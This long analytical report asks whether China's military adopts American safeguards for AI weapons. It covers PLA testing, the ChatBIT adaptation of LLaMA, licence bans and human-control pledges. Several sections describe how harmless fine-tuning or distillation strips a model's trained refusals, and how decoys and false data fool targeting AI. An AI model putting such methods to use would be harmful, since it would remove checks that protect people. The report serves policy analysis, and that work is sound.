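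Congress gets more information than the public does. Until the end of 2029, the defense secretary must send it an annual report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The entry *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* in AGORA, a database of AI laws, also records a provision on notifying Congress of waivers. But these reports don't help a rival learn how to run a good review unless somebody publishes them.

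A government working only from public material could write a similar directive, adopt the same five principles and give three senior officials the power to approve weapons. It would not learn what evidence persuaded the American officials to approve a weapon, or whether they have ever rejected one. Much of the unpublished material has to stay secret because an enemy could exploit it. The Pentagon could more safely publish how many weapons it has reviewed and rejected, and how often it has waived the review. Those figures would at least show whether the review has stopped any weapons.

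Secrecy would also hide a decline in the reviews. If the Pentagon kept the wording of the directive but let the reviews become a formality, a foreign reader would see almost no difference, and a rival imitating the United States would be copying a model that no longer worked.

### Do rivals react when Washington loosens its rules?

Rivals notice changes in American rules. In June 2026 Life.ru, a Russian news site that receives state funding, relayed a Bloomberg story about changes in American targeting doctrine. The article described a larger future role for AI in choosing targets, but the headline said the Pentagon would entrust the choice to AI. News of a looser rule can become exaggerated as it spreads, while any remaining checks get less attention.

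Governments also study each other's rules directly. Trump's memorandum orders American intelligence agencies to prioritize collecting information on foreign AI, including how other countries govern it. Chinese and Russian agencies very likely do the same.

It is much harder to show that a rival changed its own rules as a result. The best-documented reactions are American. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes the view that the United States may have to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that any discussion of the policy has to include what adversaries are doing. These statements show that rivals' behaviour, or at least beliefs about it, can become an argument for looser rules. Chinese and Russian officials could easily make the same argument about the United States, but that does not show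 that this reasoning has changed what their forces do.

The timing of the V2U also suggests that Russia wasn't simply reacting to American policy. According to Just Security, Russia deployed it in February 2025, before the cuts to the American test office, the January strategy and Trump's memorandum, so none of them can have prompted it. The stricter-sounding directive of 2023 evidently didn't discourage the deployment either. Russia had more immediate reasons to deploy it, above all Ukrainian jamming.

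The American record doesn't show that any rival has removed a safeguard in response to a change in U.S. rules. Good evidence would be a Chinese or Russian directive that dropped a test or an approval step soon after an American change, along with internal papers that cited the change as a reason, but no such case is publicly known.

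## Testing and reliability in Chinese military AI

China has published nothing comparable to Directive 3000.09, the American policy on autonomous weapons. Kania (2020) wrote in *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation* that the PLA had "no known parallel" to the directive and had released no public policy on how it tested weapons. The PLA has since issued general testing rules, but outsiders still know of no Chinese rule requiring senior officials to review an autonomous weapon before it enters service.

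American guidance on testing military AI is easy to find in China. Fxbaogao, a Chinese report-sharing site, lists the Pentagon's guidebook on testing AI-enabled systems under a Chinese title. This doesn't show that anyone in the PLA has used the guidebook, but if the PLA's testing falls short of American practice, ignorance of that practice is unlikely to be the reason.

### What the PLA takes from American programmes

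In 2014 the Pentagon launched the Third Offset Strategy, an effort to stay ahead of China and Russia through robotics, autonomy and AI. Kania suggests that the announcement may have led China to redouble its work on emerging technologies, and she advises the Pentagon to be more careful about what it advertises. She also finds that Chinese assessments tend to exaggerate American capabilities. The PLA may therefore be trying to match American systems that work less well than it believes.

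Project Maven, which the Pentagon set up in 2017 to detect objects in drone video with software, has Chinese counterparts. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) describes PLA requests for software that finds, identifies and tracks targets, and notes that Israel and Ukraine have also built AI tools for military decisions. Because so many armies want the same thing, a shared purpose is poor evidence of copying. Similar vocabulary is slightly better evidence. Maven's official name was the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, and PLA analysts now describe future war as a contest of algorithm against algorithm, according to Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive*.

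Probasco and her co-authors also wrote about the PLA's purchases in Foreign Affairs. The Decoder's summary of that article, *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, says that some Chinese projects mirror the American projects Replicator and CJADC2. Replicator is a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones quickly, and CJADC2 is a plan to connect the sensors and weapons of all the American services in one network.

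But much of the Chinese work is a response to American weapons, not an imitation of them. Breaking Defense (2021) reported that papers and textbooks from China's defence universities discuss using machine learning to defeat two American drone swarms, the Navy's Locust and the Gremlins project of DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. The PLA has also asked suppliers for many tools to detect submarines, an area where the United States has a clear lead.

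This affects which safeguards the PLA is likely to pick up. An engineer who wants to jam a Gremlins swarm needs to know how the drones communicate, but doesn't need to know how the Pentagon would decide that they were safe to use.

Other ideas are largely China's own. The PLA calls its goal "intelligentized" warfare, the last of three overlapping stages of modernisation. It follows mechanisation (acquiring modern equipment) and informatisation (connecting that equipment through networks). Xi Jinping told the PLA in 2017 to speed up the third stage. *Codifying intelligentized warfare* (Mayer, 2025) describes how a textbook from China's National Defense University made intelligentized warfare the dominant model of future war in 2020.

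The dates also suggest some independence from US policy. By 2011 the PLA's official dictionary defined an "AI weapon" as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy targets automatically. Neither Directive 3000.09, issued a year later, nor the Third Offset, which came three years later, can have prompted that definition. Civilian technology also had an influence. In 2016, after Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a champion at the board game Go, PLA strategists held a workshop on what this meant for military command.

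### Chinese specialists on their own weaknesses

The Chinese military has been opaque about its AI strategy, as War on the Rocks noted in 2020, so outsiders rely heavily on what Chinese specialists write for each other. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), covers 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI published from 2020 to 2022 and concentrates on 59 that discussed obstacles.

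People from the PLA and its academies wrote 20 of the 59 papers, defence-industry engineers and researchers wrote 16, and academics at civilian universities wrote 12. The writers of the other 11 worked elsewhere or gave no affiliation. More than three-quarters of the papers appeared in journals run by the PLA, the defence industry or other parts of the government. The writers were addressing other Chinese specialists, so they had little reason to mislead foreigners.

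Bresnick also treated recommendations as evidence of weakness, because criticising the PLA in print can damage a career. If an author urged China to create standard datasets for testing AI-guided missiles, Bresnick inferred that China needed to make progress there. This is reasonable, but it may overstate the gaps a little, since researchers in every country recommend more of their own kind of work.

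Several authors complained about standards. One described systems taking shape in "scattered and chaotic conditions", and others wrote that the standardisation of intelligent weapons was still at an early stage. Developers of unmanned boats and submarines lacked robust standards. Testers use standards to decide what to measure and what counts as a pass. Without them, two institutes can test similar drones and get results that can't be compared.

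Authors from the Dalian Naval Academy wrote that some military data existed only on paper and that staff seldom digitised it. Other authors pointed out that China had no recent combat data and that its exercises lacked the scale and intensity of real combat. The lack of realistic data is a problem for testing as well as training. If engineers train a model on data from an unrealistic exercise and test it on more data from that exercise, it can pass easily and still fail in battle.

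The authors raised more varied complaints about testing itself. They wrote that nobody could try an autonomous weapon in every possible situation, that trials were expensive and sometimes dangerous, and that it was hard to measure how "intelligent" a system was. Their proposals included special test sites for unmanned equipment. Some wanted manufacturers, network suppliers and users to test their own parts first, then test the connected system. The second step matters because a drone may behave well alone but not in a swarm.

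Any military would face several of these difficulties. The Pentagon, for example, can't test every situation either. The missing standards and poorly kept data are more specific to the PLA. Bresnick concludes that Chinese experts see the lack of robust standards and testing as one of the most serious threats to China's plans for future wars. He did not systematically compare China with the United States, so his study can't show how far behind China was.

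Many of the writers also distrusted the technology. They worried that nobody could explain why a neural network had reached a decision, that an enemy could fool it with specially altered inputs, and that officers would rely on it too much. Some feared that unreliable systems would kill civilians, hit friendly forces or start a war by mistake. They still generally favoured building AI weapons, because they thought AI gave China its best chance against a stronger opponent.

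### Is the PLA becoming less worried?

Later studies give different impressions of how much the PLA worries about AI. Takagi (2025), in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, examined about 370 articles on military theory that PLA Daily printed in 2023, 132 of which dealt with military AI. Takagi, a colonel in Japan's army, concluded that the PLA was "deeply aware" of the dangers. The articles discussed weapons that escape human control, faulty training data and unintended first strikes, much as American writing on the subject does.

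The newspaper's contributors also saw a reason for optimism. One argued that AI may make many problems of conventional warfare irrelevant, just as cars ended the manure problem caused by London's 300,000 horses. The comparison is not very reassuring, because cars needed safety measures of their own, including brakes, driving tests and crash tests.

For the think tank RAND, Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 100 journal articles and news items from January 2024 to July 2025 in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*. PLA writers discussed scarce data, hidden backdoors and hallucinations (false information made up by an AI model). They paid little attention to escalation or to AI acting outside human control. The researchers could not tell whether the PLA writers lacked interest in these subjects, wrote about them in restricted journals,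 or left them to civilians.

The apparent decline in concern since 2023 may mostly reflect a difference in sampling. Bresnick searched a Chinese academic database for seven pairs of terms. Six of them combined AI or machine learning with deterrence, nuclear weapons or strategic stability, so he was bound to find people who worry about escalation. Wang and colleagues relied on 16 mostly technical journals, such as *Control Theory and Applications*, which are more likely to publish work on improving drone navigation than on how wars start.

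### What the PLA asks suppliers for

Procurement records are a useful check on what PLA specialists write because they show what the PLA was willing to pay for. CSET published its first large study of these records in October 2021, based on 343 AI-related contracts from 2020. The PLA was buying AI for uses including intelligence analysis, information warfare, maintenance and target recognition.

A second study, in September 2025, covered 2,857 notices of contracts awarded in 2023 and 2024. According to Army Recognition's *How Civilian Tech Is Powering China's Army to Rival the US*, 1,560 organisations won contracts, and nearly four in five of them won only one (338 won more). Common standards matter more as a result, because a newcomer can't rely on experience to know what military testers expect.

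The third study, the "wish list" by Probasco and colleagues, draws on more than 9,000 public requests for proposals that PLA units issued in the same two years. The units asked for software to forecast political unrest, find submarines, recognise targets, produce deepfakes and watch over military bases. One wanted to control more than 80 airborne assets at once, over distances of more than 200 miles. None of the requests was for a major weapon, and most had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months.

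Tools for checking whether AI works appear in only a few places. A unit that wanted a deepfake detector also asked for three benchmark datasets, which engineers could use to measure how well a detector performs. Other units wanted to stress-test encryption and find hidden backdoors in software. One request for cameras specified an "erroneous capture rate" below one in ten million. The PLA can therefore set a numerical standard, but none of these examples concerns whether a weapon's software picks the right target.

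The data may miss much of the PLA's testing. Probasco and her co-authors mostly set aside requests for robots, autonomous vehicles, engineering and training, which they plan to cover in later papers. A contract to test an autonomous vehicle would probably be among those left out. The PLA may also do much of its testing at its own bases, without hiring anyone, and the data don't include its classified purchases.

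The short deadlines are also hard to interpret. Six months leaves little time to test a system in different seasons and terrain, but it is long enough to build a prototype that soldiers can try out and discard. Cheap early trials can improve reliability if the PLA then tests the successful prototypes more thoroughly before buying them in large numbers. The requests don't show whether it does, because they record only what a unit wanted, not whether any company delivered it, whether it worked or whether anyone uses it.

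| Study | Material | Period | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bresnick | 130 journal articles, 59 studied closely | 2020–2022 | Search terms favoured nuclear weapons and strategic stability |
| Takagi | About 370 PLA Daily articles, 132 on AI | 2023 | A single official newspaper |
| Wang and colleagues | More than 100 articles and news items | January 2024–July 2025 | Mostly technical journals, some available only as abstracts |
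| Probasco and colleagues | More than 9,000 requests for proposals | 2023–2024 | Largely leaves out robots, autonomous vehicles and training |

### Testing rules and test bases

China has tested conventional weapons for decades and has several test bases. In February 2022 the PLA brought in new regulations on equipment testing. Janes reported that their 56 articles cover performance tests throughout a weapon's life, combat trials, and assessments after the weapon enters service. The regulations also refer to the PLA's aim of introducing "intelligentised" technology.

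Zhou Chenming, a researcher at a Beijing think tank, told Minnie Chan of the South China Morning Post that the regulations were mainly meant to "let the PLA make the final decision", because the PLA uses the weapons. This reduces one conflict of interest, since arms makers have a motive to approve their own products. It does less to address conflicts of interest within the military, such as when a general has promised his superiors a new drone and wants it to pass. Congress created the American operational test office to deal with that problem.

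China separates performance tests from combat trials, much as the United States separates developmental from operational testing. Chinese officials may have had the American system in mind, but the division is sensible enough that they could have arrived at it on their own. The division works better for tanks than for neural networks, because engineers can retrain a network overnight and change how it behaves.

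More specialised work has appeared since 2024. Wang and colleagues cite a framework from the PLA Army Research Institute for rating how vulnerable different PLA AI systems are, and a 2025 article on designing a platform to combine test data from different kinds of equipment. According to Defense One, recent guidance sets rules for how units collect, label and track data, and the results feed into training scenarios and reviews after exercises. On paper, these efforts respond to complaints like those Bresnick found. But the PLA has had trouble with copied year-end reports, so units may not follow the guidance.

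### Testing AI by trying to fool it

The most concrete evidence of adversarial testing, in which someone deliberately tries to make a system fail, comes from what the PLA calls "counter-AI warfare". In an exercise at Zhurihe, the base of China's opposing force, a Red commander set out decoy guns and imitated the signals of real units. The Blue force's sensors and AI-assisted targeting identified the decoys as real artillery. Blue revealed its positions by firing at them, and had lost more than half of its fire units by the time the controllers called a halt.

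Defense One describes this as part of a wider effort. In August 2023 an air force drone regiment began mixing real and fake targets in its drills. In May 2025 PLA Daily explained how to attack an enemy's AI through its data, algorithms and computing power at the same time. Troops can feed it false information, exploit weak spots in its models, or destroy or overload the computers it depends on.

The PLA mainly aims to defeat American AI, but practising this will also expose weaknesses in its own systems. The exercise at Zhurihe showed that decoys could fool Blue's targeting software. This finding makes the software safer only if the engineers hear about the failure and fix it, and outsiders can't check whether they do.

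The PLA also wants officers to catch AI's mistakes. PLA Daily warned in April 2025 that commanders could become dependent on AI and repeat the biases in its training data. It proposed including deception in simulations and war games so that officers would practise spotting bad advice and overruling it. Instructors could then see when an officer overrode a wrong recommendation and ask why.

Training officers doesn't make the software more reliable, and it assumes that people can recognise an AI's errors. Some of the Chinese scholars whom Wang and colleagues reviewed doubt this, because AI can make mistakes so unlike human ones that nobody thinks to look for them. An officer who has learned to distrust blurry images may still accept a high-confidence recommendation based on a sharp image of the wrong vehicle.

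Chinese companies sell tools that could help the PLA test its AI. RealAI's RealSafe automatically creates test cases meant to trick a model, and Tencent Cloud runs a programme in which testers attack large AI models to find their flaws. China therefore has the technical ability to do adversarial testing, whether or not the PLA uses these products.

China's lack of recent combat is a harder problem. Euronews (2026) reported that Bresnick and another analyst expected Chinese AI weapons to be less realistic than American ones because China has had to rely on simulations. Combat would expose some faults, but it could miss rare software errors, as with the drones in Ukraine.

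### The Party's reasons to be cautious

China also has reasons of its own to keep people in charge of weapons. The PLA is the armed wing of the Communist Party, and its leaders insist on the Party's "absolute command". Kania reasoned that leaders who dislike giving up control to individual officers would be even less willing to give it to machines. She expected the PLA to keep humans "in" or at least "on" the loop in the near term, and she found no clear evidence that it was more inclined than other militaries to remove them. She thought Xi Jinping himself would almost certainly stay in the loop for decisions about nuclear weapons.

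This is consistent with China's separate storage of its nuclear warheads and with what its officials and officers say. BusinessWorld reports that Chinese defence leaders have publicly promised to keep humans in control of weapons. In 2024 Lieutenant General He Lei called for tight limits on AI in war and insisted that life-and-death decisions stay with people. Human-in-the-loop command is still the norm in PLA writing.

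But the arrangement leaves a lot of room for AI. *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs* (Iida 2022) describes a Chinese debate about a future in which "human-machine collaborative decision making" is the norm and AI shares command with officers. An officer in such a system might formally approve every attack but see only the options the software chose.

The Party's distrust of people could even increase its reliance on machines. The PLA has long complained of officers who can't judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions or handle surprises. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA is particularly interested in AI decision tools because it doesn't trust its officers' judgment. Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, suggests that if corruption among senior officers continues, China's leaders could turn to AI-enabled command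 to bypass disloyal ones.

The procurement records show this distrust of people. PLA units asked for software to search phones for signs of gambling and to screen the online activity of thousands of people, probably including their own personnel. The PLA might well prefer software to soldiers it distrusts, because software would not pose the same risk of gambling, bribery or questioning orders.

PLA research also shows less sign of political caution than one might expect. Wang and colleagues found no PLA articles specifically about how to keep military AI politically reliable, which engineers would presumably be writing about if the Party's fear of losing control were shaping the AI's design. They suggest that the PLA may assume any AI it uses is politically reliable. If so, the Party's concern has not yet led to much published work on how to check this.

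### Neglected testing or home-grown caution?

One explanation is that the PLA copies American capabilities quickly and neglects the work of making them reliable. Kania warned in 2020 that the drive to catch up could leave too little attention for safety and testing. The complaints about missing standards support this explanation, as do the published requests, which have short deadlines and rarely include testing tools. But the complaints date from 2020 to 2022, and the work on vulnerability ratings and data rules suggests that the PLA has at least noticed the problem. American officials have meanwhile cut their own test office by half, which may be narrowing the gap between the two countries regardless of Chinese progress.

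The other explanation is that Party control would make China cautious about military AI even without an American example to copy. This is fairly convincing for the most important decisions, especially nuclear ones. It is much less convincing for decisions made by drone operators or brigade staffs, because the leadership has reasons to distrust both officers and software, and outsiders don't know which it distrusts more.

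Both explanations could be true because they are mostly about different safeguards. Party control determines who may order an attack, while testing shows whether the weapon hits what it should. A leader can insist on approving every launch and still not know how often the guidance software misidentifies a fishing boat as a warship. He may even feel less need to find out, because his own approval seems like enough protection.

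Neither explanation can be tested properly with the available material. Problems described in an article about weak testing may already have been solved at a secret institute, and an article about strict human control may only say what the Party wants readers to believe. Even PLA authors may not know about the most advanced projects. Kania mentions that exported Chinese drones have occasionally crashed, one of the few outside signs of hardware reliability, but all air forces lose drones, and a crash doesn't show how well the software was tested. A Chinese AI weapon kept out of service after failing its trials would be much better evidence, but no such case is publicly known.

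China's control over who may order the use of force appears to have arisen independently, although Chinese writers discuss it in American terms. Its general system of weapons testing probably arose independently too. Standards for testing AI weapons can provisionally be classed as "left out" as of 2022, because China's own specialists said the country lacked them while the PLA pursued weapons similar to American ones. China has since started to develop its own testing methods, but there is no public evidence that they have ever delayed a weapon. It also has no known copy of the American senior review, though a secret one could exist.

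## Downloadable American language models in Chinese military use

Chinese military researchers have built some of their tools on American large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to answer questions and write. Meta, the owner of Facebook, had made the model they wanted available to download, so they didn't need to take apart a wreck or learn from a foreign instructor.

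### What comes with the file

A model's weights are the billions of numbers that its developer adjusts during training. Many companies keep the weights on their own servers and let customers query the model over the internet. If a company releases the weights, anyone can download, inspect and modify the model (Fortune, 2026).

A downloaded model is identical to the original, unlike a copied jet engine, which tends to be worse. The user benefits from the developer's tacit knowledge without having to acquire it, but the file does not include several of the safeguards.

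| Safeguard | Where it is | Does it come with a download? |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals of harmful requests | In the weights | Yes, but further training can weaken them |
| Filters that check questions and answers | Separate software, usually on the provider's servers | Only if the user installs one |
| Licence terms | A legal text | Yes, but the company has to enforce them |
| Monitoring for misuse | The provider's logs and staff | No |

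Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in July 2024 that closing models would not keep them from China, because spies could carry one out on a thumb drive. Gizmodo's *Open Source Bites Back* quotes this argument. He may be right about the spies, but a stolen model, like a downloaded one, would come without the provider's filters and monitoring.

### ChatBIT

The best-known Chinese military tool built on Llama is ChatBIT, a chatbot for intelligence work. *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) described it in a Chinese defence journal. Four of the paper's six authors worked at two civilian universities in Beijing. The other two, Geng Guotong and Li Weiwei, worked at institutes of the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's leading research body.

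The team wanted help with open-source intelligence, which analysts gather from public material such as news sites. Existing models made up too many facts for the team to use them directly. The team therefore trained Meta's LLaMA-13B further on about 100,000 dialogue records collected online.

The team very probably used the first version of LLaMA, although two accounts call it Llama 2. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, a Reuters report (Pomfret and Pang, 2024), gives February 2023 as the model's release date, but Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* (2023) dates Llama 2 to 18 July 2023, so the February date fits the first LLaMA. *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) describes a model trained on one trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), which also fits the first LLaMA, since Meta used about two trillion for Llama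 2.

Meta released the first LLaMA only as a raw model, without training it to refuse harmful requests. Llama 2 came in both a raw version and a chat version that had such training. Meta also had no public chat service running on the first LLaMA, so there were no filters or monitoring to leave behind. The ChatBIT team therefore probably started with a model that had almost no technical safeguards, unlike the Soviet engineers who copied an American mine with a safety device they could leave out.

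The researchers compared ChatBIT with Vicuna-13B, a general chatbot that American academics had also made from the first LLaMA. ChatBIT scored 2.4 points higher on a measure called BLEU and 1.6 to 3.2 points higher on three versions of another, ROUGE. Both measures count how many words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer. An answer that gave a missile's range as 300 km instead of 3,000 km would lose very few points, so these scores give little support to the team's conclusion that ChatBIT is more accurate and reliable. In a more relevant example that Cheung reports, ChatBIT correctly described the US Army Research Laboratory and Vicuna did not, but this was a single question chosen by ChatBIT's makers.

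Reuters also reported that ChatBIT beat models "roughly 90% as capable" as GPT-4. Cheung's account suggests that this figure describes Vicuna, not ChatBIT. Vicuna's makers had claimed that it reached about 90% of ChatGPT's quality, with GPT-4 as the judge.

### A research paper or a fielded system?

Zhang and colleagues wrote that they would explore using ChatBIT for strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions. They did not say whether anyone had put it into service, and Reuters could not confirm its capabilities. Gizmodo's headline that China's military "makes full use" of Llama goes well beyond this evidence. Cheung writes that such adaptations are improving China's defence capabilities, which also overstates the case because the evidence is mostly research papers and simulations.

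Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called the 100,000 dialogues "a drop in the ocean" beside the trillions of tokens used to train most models. She had an interest in playing the story down, and the comparison is a little unfair because adapting a model takes far less material than building one. Vicuna's makers had used only about 70,000 conversations. Her doubts about what the team had achieved are still reasonable.

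ChatBIT was one of several such projects. Cheung describes a simulation by researchers at AVIC, a state aircraft maker, in which Llama 2 helped choose how to jam enemy radar and raised the program's score by 25 to 31 percent. Researchers at an institute of the arms maker NORINCO explored using Llama 2 to control simulated troops. In *Artificial Eyes*, a study for the security company Recorded Future, Haver (2025) found PLA patent applications from as late as December 2024 that mention Meta's models. Geng, of the ChatBIT team, was among the applicants that month. The projects and patent applications show sustained interest, but they don't show that Chinese troops have relied on Llama in an operation.

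### The ban on military use

Meta's *LLaMA License Agreement* allowed only non-commercial research and prohibited military and surveillance uses. A breach ended the licence automatically, and disputes would go to a court in San Mateo County, California, but this is unlikely to deter a Chinese military institute. The *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* also banned military, warfare and espionage uses. The *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* keeps that ban and forbids users to remove safety measures.

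Meta told Reuters that any use of its models by the PLA was unauthorised. It told Gizmodo that the alleged role of a "single, and outdated" model was irrelevant when China was investing more than a trillion dollars in technology. Meta didn't explain in either statement how it could have enforced the ban. Cheung calls such terms "paper tigers". Enforcement was also weak at other developers, and for models whose weights weren't released. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) reported that only three of ten leading developers disclosed how they enforced their rules.

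Days after the Reuters story, Meta opened Llama to American defence agencies and their contractors. Clegg (2024) said in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* that Scale AI was adapting Llama for tasks such as planning operations and finding adversaries' vulnerabilities. Meta's published policy still bans military use, so these agencies and contractors evidently have a special exception.

The ban therefore mainly affects which armed forces may use Llama. It doesn't require anyone to test a military tool or have an officer check its output. The first licence came closer to such a requirement. For uses where a failure could seriously hurt people, Meta told users to design their own procedures to keep people reasonably safe even if the software failed.

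### How much further training weakens refusals

Later Llama models are trained to refuse harmful requests, but adapting a model can weaken its refusals, even when the material used is harmless. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on eight models in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. One of them, Llama 3.1, originally complied with 0.7% of the harmful requests in their test. After further training on some kinds of harmless material, it complied with 34% to 59%, and a more extensive form of training raised this to between 53% and 84%. Other harmless material left its refusals almost intact.

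Of the 138 adapted versions of the eight models, 84 became at least ten percentage points more compliant. The models still distinguished internally between harmful and harmless requests, but they refused fewer of the harmful ones.

It is hard to predict how much further training will weaken a model's refusals. Training on medical questions barely affected a Llama model's refusals in experiments by Cao and colleagues, but in *RefusalGuard* (2026), the same model complied with 33% to 38% of harmful requests after training on that subject. A developer who adapts a model therefore has to measure the effect each time. Most of Cao's team work at institutes in Beijing, so Chinese developers can easily learn of the problem.

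### Refusals as a military safeguard

An army may not lose anything important when a model stops refusing requests. Developers train models to refuse mainly to stop the public from getting help with crimes, and soldiers have legitimate reasons to ask about explosives. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026), which treats refusals as a fault, found that some models rejected up to 98.2% of a set of military questions written by American veterans.

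Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR 2025*, argue that existing safety tests don't cover the rules soldiers have to follow. They wrote 519 multiple-choice questions based on American texts on the law of war, the rules of engagement and military ethics, and gave them to 21 models. One question is about what limits an attack that would probably kill 15 civilians. The models' average scores ranged from 81% to 95%. The researchers counted every refusal as a failure, and found that ordinary military terms such as "hostile intent" seemed to trigger some refusals. Their test is a better guide to military use than a count of refusals, although a model can pick the right rule from three options and still break it when planning an attack.

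The objection is largely correct. A model can refuse to explain how to rob a bank and still misread a satellite image. An officer who checks a model's work can keep it under close human control even if it refuses nothing. Refusals might occasionally stop an unlawful order, such as a request to plan a massacre, but an army that wanted to give such orders would be unlikely to keep a model that refused them.

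The loss of refusals is worrying mainly because it suggests that adapting a model can change behaviour nobody meant to change. If harmless training material can undo refusals, it might also affect how often the model admits uncertainty or invents a source. In that case, the original developer's test results no longer apply to the adapted model, and whoever adapted it has to test it again.

### Did the adapters add their own tests?

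The ChatBIT team tested how well the model answered questions. Neither the team's abstract nor Cheung's longer account mentions tests of how it handles planted disinformation or conflicting reports, which are both common in open-source intelligence. The team did try to reduce invented facts, which fits the realist prediction that armed forces will work on the faults that hurt their own performance.

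Other PLA researchers have suggested broader safeguards. Haver describes a 2023 article from Geng's institute that recommended introducing generative AI gradually, keeping people involved and making AI-generated content traceable. It also recommended evaluating the technology after its introduction, which is too late if the first users are preparing intelligence for a commander. A 2024 article from the same institute warned that ChatGPT-like tools could have catastrophic consequences in command systems.

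PLA researchers also study American safeguards directly. In May 2024 a researcher at the Academy of Military Science published an analysis of how the United States was exploring military uses of generative AI. It covered American policy guidance, experimental testing and security measures. A Chinese official could learn more about testing from that article than from Llama's weights.

Testing methods are still under development. In *Preliminary exploration of test data analysis technology for intelligent system*, Jin and Bao (2026) argue that traditional ways of analysing test data work poorly for military AI, and propose using a language model to help. This could save a lot of work, but testers would have to check that model too.

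### The move to Chinese models

Chinese developers rely less on Llama than they once did. According to Stanford HAI, a university research institute, many Chinese laboratories first built on Llama, but the country's best models soon stopped depending on American ones. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026) reports that developers have made more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models, the largest family of derivatives on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

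The PLA began adopting models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in early 2025. By late May, Haver had found more than 150 references to them in military and defence-industry procurement records, though some came from the same documents. Reuters later saw a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that indicated use of DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Qwen, the Taipei Times reported. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick describe requests for DeepSeek models to translate documents, support propaganda and control groups of unmanned vehicles.

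The break with American technology is incomplete, because some models with Chinese names are built on American ones. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for 16 Nvidia chips for research using "DeepSeek-70B" and a Qwen model. DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter model was a version of Llama that the company had trained further, so the laboratory probably wanted an American model under a Chinese name. American officials also accuse Chinese companies of distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. According to CSET, China's commerce ministry denied this in 2026 after accusations about the Kimi K3 model. A company that distils a model can choose which answers to keep, so it can easily discard the refusals.

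Chinese users have political reasons to prefer domestic models. PLA experts present DeepSeek's success as a step towards "algorithmic sovereignty", according to the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*. Haver cites researchers at a Chinese police university who feared that ChatGPT would bring "Western capitalist values" into intelligence work. People who share this fear might see an American model's safety training as foreign ideology. Chinese models have a similar problem, because a model trained to follow the Party line could make intelligence analysis less objective.

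The move to Chinese models removes most of the small chance that the PLA would adopt American safeguards along with American software. But it could make proper testing easier, because the PLA can ask a Chinese developer how it trained a model and where the model fails, which it could hardly ask Meta's engineers.

Chinese specialists already see problems with DeepSeek. Some of those cited by the Jamestown Foundation warn that one model sometimes assigns targets too aggressively. Defence institutes also complain that results are hard to reproduce and that tests use very small samples. A model that passes all 20 trials in a test could still have a true failure rate as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. Supporters of wider use have proposed verification, watermarks and stronger login checks. Watermarks and login checks protect a model from theft and tampering but do not show whether its advice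 is good.

The provider's filters and monitoring are best classed as left out of ChatBIT, since a downloaded file could not include them. The licence's ban on military use came with the model, and the researchers disregarded it. The model probably had no trained refusals to remove. Teams that adapted later Llama chat models may have removed some, perhaps unintentionally, but nobody has published measurements of those tools. The PLA's own proposals for testing and human checks seem mostly independent of American practice, although some of their authors had clearly read about it.

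## The pledge to keep humans in control of military AI

A promise to keep people in charge of weapons is the easiest safeguard to copy. Diplomats have discussed such promises in Geneva since 2014. The United States, China and Russia have all accepted some version of the promise, but they disagree about what it requires.

### The first shared principles

Article 36, a British campaign group, popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. The group wanted a person to know enough about each attack to judge it, and to be able to stop it. A year earlier, the Pentagon had used "appropriate levels of human judgment" in its directive on autonomous weapons. An officer can exercise judgment before launch and then leave the weapon alone, whereas "control" suggests that someone can still intervene while it operates.

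The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which also produced the 1996 limits on landmines. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. Since 2017 a Group of Governmental Experts has done most of the work on autonomous weapons.

In 2019 the CCW's members endorsed eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons. Under these principles, people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability can't pass to a machine. States should also assess and reduce risks when they design, test and deploy autonomous weapons. Another principle is that "human-machine interaction" may take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life, so an engineer loading a list of targets years before a war could count. The principles are not binding and do not define an autonomous weapon.

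### China's narrow definition

In April 2018 China told the expert group that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. Kania pointed out at the time that the Chinese air force had announced a competition for autonomous drone swarms on the same day.

China's position paper that month listed five characteristics of the weapons it had in mind. They carry a lethal payload, work without human intervention or control throughout their task, can't be stopped once started, kill regardless of conditions and targets, and teach themselves new abilities in ways that exceed human expectations. In 2022 China called weapons with these characteristics "unacceptable".

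The Harpy, an Israeli drone that China bought in the 1990s, shows how much this leaves out. A crew launches it towards an area where they expect enemy radars. It circles until it detects a radar signal that matches one in its library, then dives into the source. The crew don't know in advance which radar it will hit, and the original version had no link for calling it back. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, treats the Harpy as a true autonomous weapon in *Army of None* (2018) and mentions reports that China has reverse-engineered it.

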